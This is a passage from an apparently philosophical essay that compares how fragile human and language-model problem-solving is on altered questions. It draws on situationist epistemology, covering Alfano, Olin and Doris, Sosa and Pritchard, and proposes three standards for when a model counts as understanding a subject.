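The models lose more than people in every row of the table, but GPT-4's story figures come from only 18 stories. People can lose just as much when the edit targets their weaknesses. The Recife children's scores fell by 61 points between the stall and the bare sums, more than any model's score in the table.

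All these figures are group averages. In the grid experiment, each person saw only one version of the problems, so we can't tell from the results how many people who solved a usual grid would have failed its altered version. We would need to know that to count their brittle successes.

Testing people and models under equal conditions is also difficult. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026), for example, people attempt paired puzzles one after the other, so they have to remember the first to compare it with the second. Models see both puzzles in a single image and can compare them directly.

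Both people and models often recover when they get help, such as a hint for Gick and Holyoak's students or a way to count for GPT-4. For a model, reasoning before answering is roughly like having extra time. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. But instructions to reason step by step only narrowed the gap for the models in *PHANTOM RECALL*, and a second attempt often didn't help people with the soup.

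### The situationist challenge

Philosophers have used evidence of human fragility to attack theories of knowledge based on ability. Psychologists called *situationists* hold that people's behaviour depends less on character than on small features of their situation. Mark Alfano extended this idea to knowledge in 2012, arguing that three claims cannot all be true:

1. Most people know a great deal.
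2. Knowledge is true belief that comes from intellectual virtues, such as open-mindedness and care.
3. Most people do not have these virtues, because trivial and irrelevant features of the situation easily change how they think.

Alfano's evidence included experiments in which a small gift or a funny film made people better at solving problems. He later made a similar argument against theories that require reliable reasoning rather than good intellectual character.

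Lauren Olin and John Doris framed the worry as a dilemma in 2014. If we describe an ability broadly, such as "judging slopes by eye", people are not reliable enough to have it, because irrelevant factors affect their judgments. People may well be reliable at a more narrowly described ability, such as "judging slopes by eye when rested, in good spirits and without a heavy backpack", but that is hardly an intellectual virtue that anyone would admire or seek out.

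Defenders of ability have questioned the evidence. In one well-known experiment, people wearing heavy backpacks judged a hill to be steeper. In 2009 Frank Durgin and colleagues told some participants that the backpack contained measuring equipment, and the effect disappeared. This suggests that the others had guessed what the experimenters wanted. But the challenge also rests on other evidence. Banerjee and colleagues tested far more children than most of these experiments had participants, and found differences too large to be explained by guesses about the researchers' aims.

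Ernest Sosa replies more generally that every competence is relative to suitable conditions. A good driver is still competent even though she would skid on ice or crash if she fell asleep. That seems right for ice, which drivers know about and can avoid. It is less convincing for conditions that people never notice, such as whether a question is about coffee or stew, which nobody would think to check before trusting their own answer.

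Pritchard instead replies that knowledge can depend heavily on a person's surroundings and fairly little on her ability. A visitor who asks a passer-by for directions can come to know the way, even though she gets it right mostly because the passer-by knows it. If that is enough for knowledge, ordinary people can know a great deal without very robust abilities.

### The same dilemma for understanding

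We face a parallel dilemma about the coconut seller. Either he understands something narrower than multiplication, such as how to price several of the same item, or he does understand multiplication, and understanding requires less robustness than we thought.

Pritchard's reply is less helpful here because he thinks understanding has to come mainly from the person's own ability. A passer-by can tell the visitor which way to go, but she has to do the understanding herself.

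The narrow description is also less of a problem for understanding than for virtue. Olin and Doris can object that nobody would admire a virtue that works only when a person isn't wearing a backpack, but teachers often credit pupils with understanding one part of a subject. The ability to price several items is useful and covers indefinitely many prices and quantities. An ability to reason correctly about coffee but not stew is much harder to take seriously, because nothing about coffee explains the difference.

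We need a reason to judge a model differently from the child. If we say that he understands pricing but not written multiplication, we should be willing to say that a model understands word problems in which every number matters. But if we say that he understands multiplication despite his mistake on paper, then a single type of failure cannot show that a model does not understand division.

There may be such a reason. The coconut seller's working shows how he got 140, and children like him can price goods they have never sold. A model's explanation and its success on a new problem may both come partly from similar texts in its training data. This makes it harder to show that the model has the ability, but it does not justify a higher standard for what counts as having it.

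### Three standards for models

Suppose a model has answered a question correctly. Let *F* be the share of nearby altered questions that it fails, *H* the share that people who understand the subject fail, and *T* the largest share that is acceptable for some purpose. We could require any of the following:

- No nearby failures: *F* = 0.
- No more fragility than people who understand: *F* ≤ *H*.
- Enough stability for the purpose: *F* ≤ *T*.

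Because of Hornischer's chain argument, we should expect almost nobody to meet the first requirement across a whole subject. A proof-checking program might meet it, and we might insist on it for a nuclear reactor. But if understanding required it, the coconut seller and most of his teachers would not qualify.

The third requirement is practical, but it is about trust. Suppose a model always gets plain orders right but fails on 30% of orders that mention an irrelevant number. If 1 in 100 of a bakery's orders mentions such a number, the model will get 0.3% of all orders wrong. If half do, it will get 15% wrong. The baker may accept the first error rate and reject the second, but only the surroundings differ, as with the Covid classifier when SARS arrives.

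The remaining option is to compare models with people. Its main advantage is fairness, because we would not be denying understanding to a model for a weakness we forgive in ourselves. But *H* has to come from people who understand the subject, and the available studies mostly tested whoever signed up. People who average 71% on questions where guessing would score 50% are a poor benchmark for understanding. If we identify those who understand by their success on altered questions, we have already decided how much robustness understanding needs. It would be better to choose them another way, such as by asking them to explain their solutions to the original questions.

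### Failing on different questions

People and models often fail on different edits, so one may be more fragile by one measure and less fragile by another. For example, the nine models averaged 67.9% on real and altered riddles combined, slightly better than people's 65.8%. But the models did worse than people on the altered riddles and better on the real ones, so neither group matched the other on every kind of question.

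Requiring models to match people on every kind of question seems too strict. Studdiford and Lupyan's stronger models made less human-like errors partly because they avoided mistakes that people made, and it would be absurd to count that against them. Grzankowski and colleagues cite a warning from Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf against assuming that a solution must lack generality because it differs from a human one. Models may have trouble counting letters, just as people have trouble with long sums that a calculator does instantly.

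However, looking only at the total is too lenient, because an edit matters only if handling it is part of the ability we are ascribing. A student who can't divide does not make up for it by spelling every word in the problem correctly. The sesame edit directly tests whether someone understands why the baker needs 14 bags, while an edit that scrambles the spelling mostly tests reading. A model may fail on scrambled spelling more often than people do and still understand the arithmetic as well as they do.

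The human standard therefore cannot settle by itself whether a model understands, because we first need to decide which edits test the ability. We can then use human results to judge how much a failure should count. The earlier calculation about the sesame version depended on how often solvers who understand fail it. Researchers could estimate this rate for children by giving that version to some who can explain why the baker needs 14 bags. If half of them subtracted the seeds, the same mistake would be weak evidence that a model does not understand, provided that similar things distract models and children. If almost none did, a defender of the model would have to explain what had distracted it.
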